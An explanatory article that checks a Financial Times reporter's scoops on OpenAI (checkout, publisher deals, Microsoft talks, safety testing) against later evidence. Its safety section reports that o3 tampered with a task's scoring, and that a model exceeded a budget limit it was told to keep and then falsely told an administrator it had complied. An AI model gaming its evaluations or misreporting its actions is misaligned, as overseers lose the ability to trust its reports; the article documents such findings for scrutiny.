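# Cristina Criddle's Financial Times reporting on OpenAI and its rivals, checked against later events

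## The reporter, the sources and how a report can be checked

Cristina Criddle is a technology journalist who covers artificial intelligence from San Francisco for the *Financial Times* (FT), the London business daily. Much of her work is about the unreleased products, safety testing, staff and rivals of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Many of her stories are scoops, published before any other outlet or the company itself released the news. Outsiders can rarely check a scoop on the day it appears, but they often can months later, once the product has launched or a lawsuit has made documents public.

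Criddle covered social media before AI. A conference biography, HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle*, lists an earlier job as a technology reporter at the BBC, where she also presented on television and radio and produced the documentary *The Instagram Effect*. She then spent three years as the FT's technology correspondent in London, according to a booking agency's profile, Speakers Corner's *Cristina Criddle*, before moving to California. HubSpot also lists a gold prize at the MHP Group's 30ToWatch journalism awards in 2023 and a San Francisco Press Award in 2024. These biographies are promotional. They are useful for jobs and dates but are not evidence that her reporting is accurate.

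### What a source risks

One company's hunt for Criddle's sources during her London years is unusually well documented. Criddle describes it in *TikTok spied on me. Why?*, which The Irish Times reprinted from the FT in 2023. In spring 2022 an employee of TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, met her after weeks of hesitation and described unachievable targets, bullying and shifts of up to 18 hours. Within a week the FT ran her article on the clash between London staff and their managers. A staff member then circulated an internal document that suggested censoring the words "Financial Times" in TikTok's live broadcasts, which the company said it never did.

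That summer, members of TikTok's internal audit department tried to find out who was talking to the press. They took the location of the IP address (the number that identifies a device on the internet) from Criddle's own TikTok account and compared it with the same data for their colleagues, because a reporter and an employee in the same place at the same time might be meeting. TikTok confirmed the comparison to the BBC, according to *TikTok tracked UK journalist via her cat's account*, and said the search failed to identify any source. ByteDance admitted the episode in December 2022. In an email seen by the news agency AFP, the company's general counsel said the aim was to find links between staff and two journalists, one at the FT and one formerly at BuzzFeed, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China's ByteDance admits to using TikTok data to track journalists* (2022). Four employees left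 the company. Criddle sent ByteDance 15 questions about what its staff had taken and when, and the company never fully answered them.

So a story may withhold a name because the person would be in real danger, and a missing name is weak evidence that the source has something to hide. The case also shows that a company's flat denial can be wrong even when the company is in the best position to know. In October 2022 the Forbes journalist Emily Baker-White reported that a ByteDance team planned to use TikTok to locate particular US citizens. The company publicly replied that nobody had ever used TikTok to "target" journalists. It made its admission two months later, and Baker-White was the second reporter.

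### The newspaper's deal with OpenAI

The FT has a commercial interest in OpenAI. On 29 April 2024 the two companies announced a "strategic partnership and licensing agreement", under which ChatGPT can show users attributed summaries and quotations from FT journalism, with links to the articles. The FT is also a customer. OpenAI's announcement, *We’re bringing the Financial Times’ world-class journalism to ChatGPT* (2024), says the newspaper had bought access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, for all its employees. Tobitt (2024) reported in *FT becomes first UK newsbrand to announce licensing deal with OpenAI* that the licence covers current articles and the archive, and that the archive is for training models. The companies did not disclose the price, and TechCrunch understood the deal to be non-exclusive.

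It is unclear whether Criddle's stories about OpenAI carry a notice of this deal, and the announcement contains no promise of one. The FT's editor, Roula Khalaf, promised in 2023 to be transparent with readers about AI, but the commitments that Tobitt quotes, such as an internal register of newsroom experiments, cover the tools journalists use and not the paper's business relations. Readers should keep the paper's interest in the deal in mind, because its stories may not mention it.

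The obvious worry about the deal is that the Financial Times might treat OpenAI more gently because OpenAI pays it. OpenAI had little reason to welcome several of the stories, including one in April 2025 on shortened safety testing. That is some evidence of independence, but the deal could still have subtly affected which stories the paper pursues.

### Four kinds of sourcing

Most of the scoops rely on anonymous sources, whose identities the reporter knows but does not publish. The stories usually call them "people familiar with the matter", which can mean an engineer who did the work, an investor who heard about it or an adviser to the other side in a negotiation. Staff can describe things that no document contains, such as how rushed a team felt. But readers cannot judge how close an anonymous source was to the events or what the source hoped to gain by talking.

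Internal documents are firmer evidence, because the text exists and someone else may later produce the same document. However, they may describe a plan that was never approved. TikTok's list of words to censor was real, for example, but according to the company nobody acted on it.

An on-the-record company statement commits the company to a position. It is good evidence of what the company wants the public to believe, and usually of simple facts such as a launch date or a price. It deserves less trust on matters that embarrass the company, as ByteDance's denial showed.

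Court filings are the easiest material to misread. They look the most reliable, but a filing proves only that a party made an allegation, not that the allegation is true.

The FT's October 2025 report on the Raine family's lawsuit shows the difference. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after extensive conversations with ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. His parents sued OpenAI in August, arguing that ChatGPT was a negligent product. The FT then reported that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the family for documents about memorial services, including attendance lists, photographs and eulogies. Dupré, in *OpenAI Makes Bizarre Demand of Family Whose Son Was Allegedly Killed*, quotes the request from a document the FT had reviewed. The family amended its complaint at about the same time. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI under fire for seeking guest list of teen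 suicide victim's memorial* (2025), the new version alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI took suicide prevention off its list of "disallowed content" and only advised the model to "take care in risky situations".

This story involves at least three claims, some much better established than others. OpenAI's lawyers did ask for the memorial documents. The evidence is the text of the request and the account of the family's lawyers, who discussed it openly. "Intentional harassment" is those lawyers' description of the request. The complaint, once filed, is enough to show that the family accuses OpenAI of weakening its safeguards. The lawsuit is about whether OpenAI did weaken them and whether this led to the death.

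OpenAI responded to the complaint in a filing on 25 November 2025. It argued that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death, and that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Like the complaint, the filing presents one party's case. The two contradict each other on the cause of the death, so a claim's appearance in a court document is not enough to establish that it is true.

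The lawsuits against OpenAI are unlikely to be resolved quickly. A San Francisco judge ordered 13 of them to be coordinated on 30 January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), and the Superior Court of California's list of cases (2026) includes *Raine v. OpenAI*. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court in July that the number of suits could soon reach 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years. There were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

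### Five verdicts

The verdicts in the following sections apply to individual claims, never to whole stories, because one story can contain both a well-documented claim and a contested one. Two parts of a story are separate claims if one could be true while the other is false. For example, a report that a company will launch a certain product in a certain month at a certain price contains three claims, and the company may launch the product in a different month.

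Each claim receives one of five verdicts:

- Confirmed: a later launch, document or on-the-record statement shows that the claim was right.
- Partly confirmed: later evidence supports some of the claim's checkable parts and leaves others open or contradicts them.
- Disputed: the company or another party denies the claim, and public evidence does not settle it.
- Contradicted: later evidence shows that the claim was wrong.
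- Not checkable: no public evidence could show whether the claim was right.

A denial alone makes a claim disputed, not contradicted. Repetition doesn't confirm a claim either, because twenty outlets crediting the same FT story still rely on one set of sources. Phrases such as "plans to", "has considered" and "is prepared to" describe the situation inside a company on a particular date, so a plan that the company later dropped may still have been real when the reporter wrote about it. Taking this wording into account protects careful reporting from unfair verdicts, but it also makes some claims almost impossible to disprove publicly, which is a reason to count "not checkable" claims neither for nor against the reporter.

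### A worked example: Microsoft and the talks with OpenAI

On 18 June 2025 Criddle and three co-authors reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, was prepared to abandon talks over the future of their alliance. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public-benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and needed Microsoft's approval. Reuters summarised the story the same day in *Microsoft prepared to abandon high-stakes talks with OpenAI, FT reports* (Varghese and Babu, 2025). According to that summary, Microsoft had considered pausing the talks if the two sides could not agree on critical issues such as the size of its future stake, and would then rely on its existing contract, which gave it access to OpenAI's technology until 2030. The sources were "people familiar with the matter". Another summary, Pakistan Today's *Microsoft considers ending talks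 with OpenAI over equity disagreement*, reported that the stake under discussion ranged from 20 to 49 per cent.

Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. They had issued a joint statement that week saying that talks were continuing and that they were optimistic, but they were responding to an earlier *Wall Street Journal* story, so the statement does not count as a denial of the FT's story.

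Four months later the companies reached a deal, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October. Microsoft supported OpenAI's new corporate structure and held roughly 27 per cent of the company, worth about $135 billion. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. The companies loosened the arrangement again on 27 April 2026. Under the revised terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider, and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

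The June story said Microsoft was ready to leave if the two sides could not agree. They did agree, so the fact that Microsoft stayed and signed doesn't show the story was wrong. An event supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and counts against the claim only if it is less likely. A signed deal is about as likely either way. Companies with a serious fallback often sign deals, sometimes on better terms because the other side believes in the fallback.

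The looser terms of 2026 do not prove that Microsoft was prepared to walk away all along. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Insists He’s Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026) collects on-the-record remarks by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, about spending 15 to 18 months re-establishing the relationship and being "sort of set free" by the October contract. His remarks suggest a long and difficult renegotiation, but they do not mention a plan to walk away. The freedom Microsoft gained by signing the contract is poor evidence that it had been ready to refuse it.

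The smaller claims are better supported. OpenAI's announcement describes Microsoft's rights as "extended" through 2032, so there was an earlier contract with an earlier end date. The announcement doesn't establish whether that date was 2030, so the claim about the existing contract is partly confirmed on this evidence. The final stake of 27 per cent falls inside the reported range, but the range was wide enough to include most plausible outcomes. The claim was also about what negotiators were discussing in June, which the final stake cannot confirm.

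The headline claim, that Microsoft was prepared to walk away, cannot be checked against the public record as of December 2026. An internal Microsoft document could change that, and such documents do become public. In Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI, a lawyer questioned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about a January 2023 memo to the company's board that projected a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI, as GeekWire reported. A similar memo from spring 2025, setting out what Microsoft would do if the talks failed, would nearly settle the matter. Even then, the sources' motives would remain in doubt, because a threat to leave is useful in a negotiation whether or not it is sincere, and the "people familiar with the matter" may have included people who wanted OpenAI to read about it.

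### Which stories

The following sections cover stories that carry Criddle's byline, that other outlets repeated with credit to the FT, and that later events or documents may help to check. Other FT stories are included only for context, are attributed to the newspaper, and do not count towards Criddle's record. The selection is not based on a complete public list of her articles, so it over-represents widely repeated scoops. It mostly leaves out routine news and minor exclusives that no other outlet picked up, whether they proved right or wrong.

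It is hard to tell which way this biases the selection. A leak about a coming product, such as the one about a checkout inside ChatGPT, gets attention again if the product appears, which favours confirmed stories. But dramatic claims about a company's conduct also spread widely, and those are the ones that draw denials. The share of confirmed claims in this selection therefore can't be used to estimate how often Criddle's reporting as a whole is right.

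## Product and revenue reports checked against what OpenAI launched

On 16 July 2025 Criddle and two FT colleagues, Hannah Murphy and Daniel Thomas, reported that OpenAI planned to let people pay for products inside ChatGPT and to charge merchants a commission on those sales. ChatGPT already recommended products, but buyers had to follow a link to the retailer's website. *OpenAI to take cut of ChatGPT's shopping sales, FT reports*, a summary on the investment site TipRanks, gives the byline.

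Kachwala (2025) summarised the FT story for Reuters in *OpenAI working on payment checkout system within ChatGPT, FT reports*, attributing it to "multiple people familiar with the proposals". OpenAI declined to comment, and Shopify, the e-commerce company named in the story as a partner, did not respond. OpenAI had a financial motive for the project, since it had lost around $5 billion in 2024, although its revenue was running at $10 billion a year by June 2025.

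The story contained three claims that could turn out right or wrong independently:

- OpenAI was building a way to pay inside ChatGPT.
- Merchants would pay OpenAI a commission on those orders.
- OpenAI and partners such as Shopify were already showing early versions to brands and discussing financial terms.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched the feature as Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025, eleven weeks after the story. As OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes it, a user might ask for running shoes under $100, and ChatGPT would list some. If the seller had joined the scheme, the user could tap "Buy", confirm the delivery and payment details, and finish the order without leaving the chat. ChatGPT then passed the order to the merchant, which accepted or declined it, took the payment through its usual provider and shipped the goods. At first, people in the US could buy only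 single items from US Etsy sellers, though OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon".

The launch confirms the first claim, and OpenAI's statement in its announcement that merchants "pay a small fee on completed purchases" confirms the second. The announcement did not give the rate. The technology news site The Information put it at 4 per cent for Shopify merchants, according to InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information*.

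OpenAI's announcement only partly confirms the claim about early versions. OpenAI wrote that it had developed the underlying protocol with the payments company Stripe and "leading merchant partners", so some merchants worked on the system before the public saw it. The protocol is a shared set of technical rules for passing orders between ChatGPT and a shop. The announcement also named brands that would soon join, including Glossier and SKIMS, and OpenAI presumably showed them something and discussed money before they signed up. But the announcement doesn't show that these conversations had begun by mid-July, or that Shopify took part in them.

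The commission is the more impressive of the two confirmed claims. An outsider could have guessed that a checkout was coming, because OpenAI had improved ChatGPT's shopping results and announced a partnership with Shopify earlier in 2025. It was harder to guess how OpenAI would make money from it, because OpenAI could have charged for prominent placement or offered the checkout free to attract subscribers. Criddle and her colleagues reported the commission in advance, so their sources probably knew the plan.

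### OpenAI changes course

The feature did not last long in its original form. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) that it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it concentrated on helping people find products. It said the first version had not offered enough "flexibility". People buying from Shopify merchants would now pay on the merchant's site, in a browser inside ChatGPT. Walmart got an app within ChatGPT that used Walmart's accounts and payment system.

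Poor sales probably mattered too. Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026) reported that Walmart's Daniel Danker told WIRED conversion rates were three times lower for purchases completed inside ChatGPT than for those that sent shoppers to Walmart's website. The figure comes from a single retailer that was promoting its own shopping assistant, Sparky, at the time. But it fits a report by the search-marketing site Search Engine Land that people researched products in ChatGPT without buying them there, and that few merchants were actively using the checkout.

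OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout gradually. A spokesperson said it was moving into apps, and TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* noted that the company's documentation still offered it to approved partners after the March announcement. By November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) described it as wound down.

The Bloomberg story was about its successor. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) pay for things. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the steps. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items and total before each purchase and approves them with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the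 real one.

Wallet is designed differently from Instant Checkout. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), businesses can accept these payments with their existing systems, without building a special connection to ChatGPT. But they can still refuse the agents. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and United Airlines has announced that it will block them from booking tickets. Wallet is available only to US Pro subscribers for now, and OpenAI is not taking a cut of purchases, according to CNBC reporting that Constantin cites.

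By late 2026 OpenAI had dropped most of the original checkout, and its newest payment product carried no commission. That was a commercial disappointment for OpenAI, but it doesn't count against the July 2025 story. Criddle and her colleagues reported what the company planned to build and how it planned to charge, and OpenAI carried out both plans. They didn't predict that ChatGPT would become a major shop.

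### Payments to news publishers

Two years earlier, in June 2023, Criddle and colleagues had reported that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Adobe were in talks with publishers about paying to use news content in AI products. The talks involved the reporters' own employer. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Google and Microsoft negotiate the future of journalism* reports that News Corp, Axel Springer, *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* had each spoken to at least one of the AI companies. The talks were at an early stage and centred on a kind of subscription, with estimates of $5 million to $20 million a year for the right to train models on a publisher's news.

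The first deal came about four weeks later, on 13 July 2023. OpenAI agreed to license part of the Associated Press news agency's text archive and to give the agency access to its technology and expertise in return, according to the Associated Press (2023). They did not disclose the price. Nick Diakopoulos, a professor at Northwestern University, told the agency that such deals also protected AI companies against losing access to material if courts ruled against them. The agreement shows that OpenAI was willing to license news, but it is weak evidence about OpenAI's talks with the four publishers that The Decoder lists, because the Associated Press was not one of them.

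*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, after nine months of negotiations with OpenAI, according to a running list of deals and lawsuits by the trade publication Press Gazette. Those negotiations would have started in late March, well before the FT's story about coming payments. This is better evidence and helps to confirm that the talks were real, even though they ended in a lawsuit.

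The other three publishers all eventually signed with OpenAI. News Corp had signed by May 2024, according to CJR's *Licensing deals, litigation raise raft of familiar questions* (2024), and *The Guardian* followed in February 2025. *The Guardian*'s contract, signed 20 months after June 2023, is weak evidence of who was in talks then. There is more evidence about Axel Springer, because its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, openly discussed the terms he wanted.

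Döpfner's first choice was payment by use, as in music streaming, because he thought a flat annual fee would leave smaller regional publishers worse off. Some publishers later tried this. In August 2024 Axel Springer and the FT agreed to license their content to ProRata.ai, a start-up that planned to share revenue according to how much of each publisher's work went into an answer. In March 2026 the British publisher Reach signed a deal under which Amazon pays it according to usage.

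The FT was taking part in the talks it reported on. MediaPost's *Publishers And Tech Companies Are In Talks About AI Payment* quotes the newspaper as saying it was "engaging in constructive dialogue with the relevant companies", and the FT signed a deal with OpenAI in April 2024. Its management knew first-hand that talks were happening, so the central claim is very secure. But the paper also had a financial interest in the story, since a published price of up to $20 million a year could help any publisher still negotiating.

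That price range is not checkable, because later contracts cannot show which figures people were mentioning in June 2023. Press Gazette cites 2024 reports that OpenAI was offering publishers $1 million to $5 million a year. News Corp's contract was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. These reported prices fall on both sides of the range, but News Corp owns many titles and the contracts cover different uses.

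The claims about Google are partly confirmed. According to The Decoder's summary, Google had reportedly agreed to license news for training and had presented a model to *The Guardian* and News UK, News Corp's British newspaper business. Google confirmed at the time that it was talking to publishers but would not discuss the content of the talks. Its first group of AI deals with publishers, in December 2025, included *The Guardian*, but Press Gazette reports that these were not licensing deals. Google may have changed its mind in the two and a half years between, or the original description may have overstated what it had agreed to.

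AI companies were not willing to pay every publisher. Mumsnet, a British parenting forum, suggested a licence to OpenAI, which replied that it was more interested in data that wasn't easily accessible online. Mumsnet began legal action in July 2024. By May 2026 publishers had brought around a dozen claims against OpenAI. Most of these aren't evidence for or against the 2023 report, because a publisher can sue without ever having negotiated.

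### Advertising, adult mode and the superapp

Three later FT reports on OpenAI's products are only context here, because Criddle's byline on them is not established. In December 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI was considering advertising, and OpenAI introduced ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. In March 2026 the FT reported that OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT's "adult mode", a planned setting for sexual content. In June 2026 it reported on a planned "superapp". Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026) described the superapp as a rebuilt ChatGPT with agents, coding tools and outside apps such as Booking.com and Canva.

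### Why product reports are the easiest to check

When a company launches a product, the company itself publishes the date, the features and usually something about the price, so reports about the product can be checked without another leak or court testimony. Eleven weeks after the anonymously sourced checkout story, an OpenAI web page confirmed two of its claims. There might never be a comparable way to check an account of how staff felt about a rushed deadline.

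However, a launch is much stronger evidence that a report was right than the lack of a launch is that it was wrong. If OpenAI had cancelled the checkout in August 2025, the July story would have been just as accurate, but no launch would have confirmed it.

Only evidence about the plan itself can contradict a report of a plan. An internal document showing that OpenAI had already ruled out a commission in July 2025 would be such evidence. A launch with a different design would be weaker evidence, because the company might have changed the design after the report, and a longer delay makes that more likely. The absence of a commission in ChatGPT Wallet, sixteen months after the story, is therefore irrelevant to the verdict.

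It also means that product scoops can make a reporter's record look better than it is. A launch confirms a correct report, but a mistaken one may never be shown to be wrong, because the company could have abandoned the plan. Specific details that a reporter could easily have got wrong, such as who would pay whom, therefore deserve more credit than the bare news that a company was working on something.

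| Claim | Date | Outcome | Time to outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI was building a checkout inside ChatGPT | July 2025 | Instant Checkout launched; OpenAI stepped back from it in March 2026 | 11 weeks | Confirmed |
| Merchants would pay a commission | July 2025 | Merchants paid "a small fee" at launch | 11 weeks | Confirmed |
| OpenAI and partners were showing early versions to brands and discussing terms | July 2025 | OpenAI credited merchants with helping to develop the system; timing and terms remain open | 11 weeks | Partly confirmed |
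| AI companies were discussing payment with publishers | June 2023 | Associated Press deal, then many others; *New York Times* talks ended in a lawsuit | 4 weeks to the first deal | Confirmed |
| Estimates for training rights ran from $5 million to $20 million a year | June 2023 | Later reported prices fell below, within and above the range | None | Not checkable |
| Google had agreed to license news and was presenting a model to publishers | June 2023 | Google confirmed talks; its December 2025 deals were not licences | 2½ years | Partly confirmed |

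## Safety reports checked against documents and company denials

On 11 April 2025 Criddle reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its new models from months to days. This report is harder to verify than the checkout story because OpenAI did not have to publish how long its testers had. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law made AI companies tell the public what their models could do, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

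According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the story relied on eight people familiar with the testing. TechBriefly (2025) describes them as OpenAI staff or outside testers whose work included checking whether users could trick a model into explaining how to make a biological weapon. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI expected to release as soon as the following week. They said the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI was putting fewer resources into them. One current tester called this "reckless". Another person told the FT that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months, a detail that Windows Central repeats.

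The sources also criticised the methods, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI was testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model still in development, which a former technical employee called bad practice. Another complaint concerned fine-tuning, or training a model further on specialised material. Testers can use it to estimate how dangerous a model might become if somebody adapted it for, say, biology. OpenAI's safety report on its o3-mini model gave such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

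In the story, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also said automated tests had made the work more efficient, the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests. In these replies, OpenAI defended faster testing but did not deny that testers had less time.

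### What OpenAI published about o3

The story was right about the release date. OpenAI dated the system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini 16 April 2025, the Wednesday after the story appeared. This shows that at least one source knew the launch schedule, but that source may not have known much about the tests.

In the same card, OpenAI wrote that METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, worked on earlier checkpoints of the two models for a period that "spanned 15 days". That is far less than six months, but more than twice as long as the "less than a week" that some of Criddle's sources described. OpenAI did not state how long its own staff had, or how long it gave the other outside testers (Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes). The METR figure therefore partly confirms the claim about days instead of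 months, but the shortest periods in the story remain unconfirmed.

The card also confirms the use of checkpoints, which OpenAI had not denied. According to the card, outside testers received final launch candidates as well, and OpenAI repeated this in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. But OpenAI's description of METR's work mentions only the earlier checkpoints. People dispute whether the differences between those checkpoints and the final model matter, and outsiders would need access to both to find out.

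The claim that testing had become less thorough is also disputed. The short tests found troubling behaviour and probably revealed more than superficial testing would have. METR caught o3 tampering with the scoring of one programming task in 5 of 24 attempts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave a model a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and later told an administrator that it had kept within the original one. Pattern Labs tried o3 on 36 hacking challenges. It solved most of the easy ones and none of the hardest.

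However, a list of findings cannot show what the testers would have found with another month. METR saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that METR might not have been able to detect this from the model's outputs. OpenAI adds that outsiders can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a fully trained model. More testing time after training would not fix that problem, because it depends on when testers get access as well as for how long.

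In February 2024, more than a year before o3's release, the FT reported that AI companies were pressing the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, to work faster. The report suggests that companies already saw lengthy testing as an obstacle. It is included only as context because Criddle's byline on it has not been established. The institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, later tested o3 for cyber, chemical, biological and autonomous capabilities. OpenAI gave no dates for this testing in the o3 system card, so the card is not evidence for or against the earlier pressure.

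### Whether GPT-4 is a fair comparison

The story relies heavily on comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few weeks for o3, and the comparison is only partly fair. By 2025 OpenAI had large sets of standard test questions that software could mark, and it ran o3 and the older o1 on many of the same ones. Repeating a test takes far less time than inventing it, so the two periods could, in principle, have involved similar amounts of checking.

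Automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has already thought to look for. If testers needed two months to discover some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities, a later and more capable model might have needed at least as long. METR had about 10 days to test o1, which was not enough to identify every case where the model failed because of a fixable problem with the test rather than a lack of ability. Testers who run out of time in this way can easily underestimate what a model can do.

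The 10 days also suggest that testing time began to shrink well before o3. METR had longer with o3 than with o1, so for this one tester the time had recently gone up. According to OpenAI, more than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out in May, so some of that work took place after the public could already use it. Windows Central also recalls a 2024 report that the safety team had little time before the GPT-4o launch and that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before the tests. Testing time does seem to have fallen from months to days over two years, but probably more gradually than a comparison of GPT-4 with o3 suggests.

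### The revised Preparedness Framework

On 15 April 2025, four days after the story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring severe risks from its models and deciding what safeguards they need. When asked about the FT story that week, a spokesperson cited the new document, said the company's safety practices were still rigorous and suggested that talk of reduced testing was unfair.

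The framework is a poor answer to the story, because a policy on how to judge risks does not show how long anyone had to test o3. OpenAI released o3 a day after publishing the new version, and it was the first model released under it, so METR's 15 days of work must have begun while the old version was still the public one.

The revision supports Criddle's sources on fine-tuning. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the document. The change shows that the complaint concerned a commitment OpenAI was about to drop, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI had been skipping these tests. The company had published no such results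 for its newer models.

OpenAI also stopped assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would deal with that risk through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used the models. It had previously set the limit for release at "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards. It added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics such as Gary Marcus saw this last provision as proof that competition, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions, and the FT's sources had said the same about the shorter tests. Others praised the clearer risk categories, and one outside safety researcher thought it reasonable to drop persuasion because it is hard to measure before release.

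### Assessors inside OpenAI

Until late 2026, outside testers mostly worked through the same kind of connection customers use, with some extra permissions. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without the usual safeguards, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

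On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a different arrangement, in which staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the aim is to examine risks that depend on a developer's internal systems and practices and that tests through an external interface can miss. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.

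This is less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

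Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to begin a six-week pilot with OpenAI in early December. OpenAI decides on any request for more access and may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to the lab's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But Transluce takes no payment and can report which requests OpenAI refused. It will also give an unredacted version of its findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

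Assessors like these could in future check some claims of the kind Criddle reported, because they can read records of internal tests and judge whether the tests were any good. They are much less able to replace her sources. According to Apollo's statement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a deadline had ruined a test, the public might therefore never learn of it through Apollo, although Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had declined to attest to something.

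The programme reveals almost nothing about events in 2025. The assessors are studying current models and training runs, and none of their announced tasks is to reconstruct the schedule for o3. OpenAI's decision to let them in is also not an admission that its earlier testing was inadequate. Altman promised them access after OpenAI's own AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and after OpenAI's rival Anthropic had announced a similar programme, and either event would be enough to explain the promise.

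### The ethics lead's departure

In August 2026 the FT published two stories about OpenAI's safety staff. *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reported that Chloé Bakalar, who had come from Meta, left in July without any public announcement. The second story was about the Preparedness team. The republished text of the first has no byline, and accounts of the second don't name its author, so neither can be confirmed as Criddle's and both serve here only as context.

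An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed Bakalar's exit in the story by thanking her for her contributions. One person familiar with her role said she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her. The spokesperson did not contradict this, but said ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" at OpenAI. Bakalar declined to comment, but the story quotes her making a similar point at a recent conference, where she said no AI developer should have just one person as its moral centre.

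The FT reported Bakalar's departure as one of several "as safety concerns mount". Heidecke, who had defended the shorter tests in 2025, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, had also left. The timing is accurate, but it does not explain why Bakalar left. The chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer also announced in August that they were leaving, and a source told Axios, in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, that people viewed the executive departures as a clearing-out of underperforming leaders. The source may have had reasons to describe them that way. There is no direct evidence that either safety concerns or poor performance led to Bakalar's departure.

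### Whether OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team

The second, more serious story came in mid-August, when the FT reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed models for catastrophic risks, and senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI called the change "streamlining" ahead of its planned stock-market listing. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out that the change came weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

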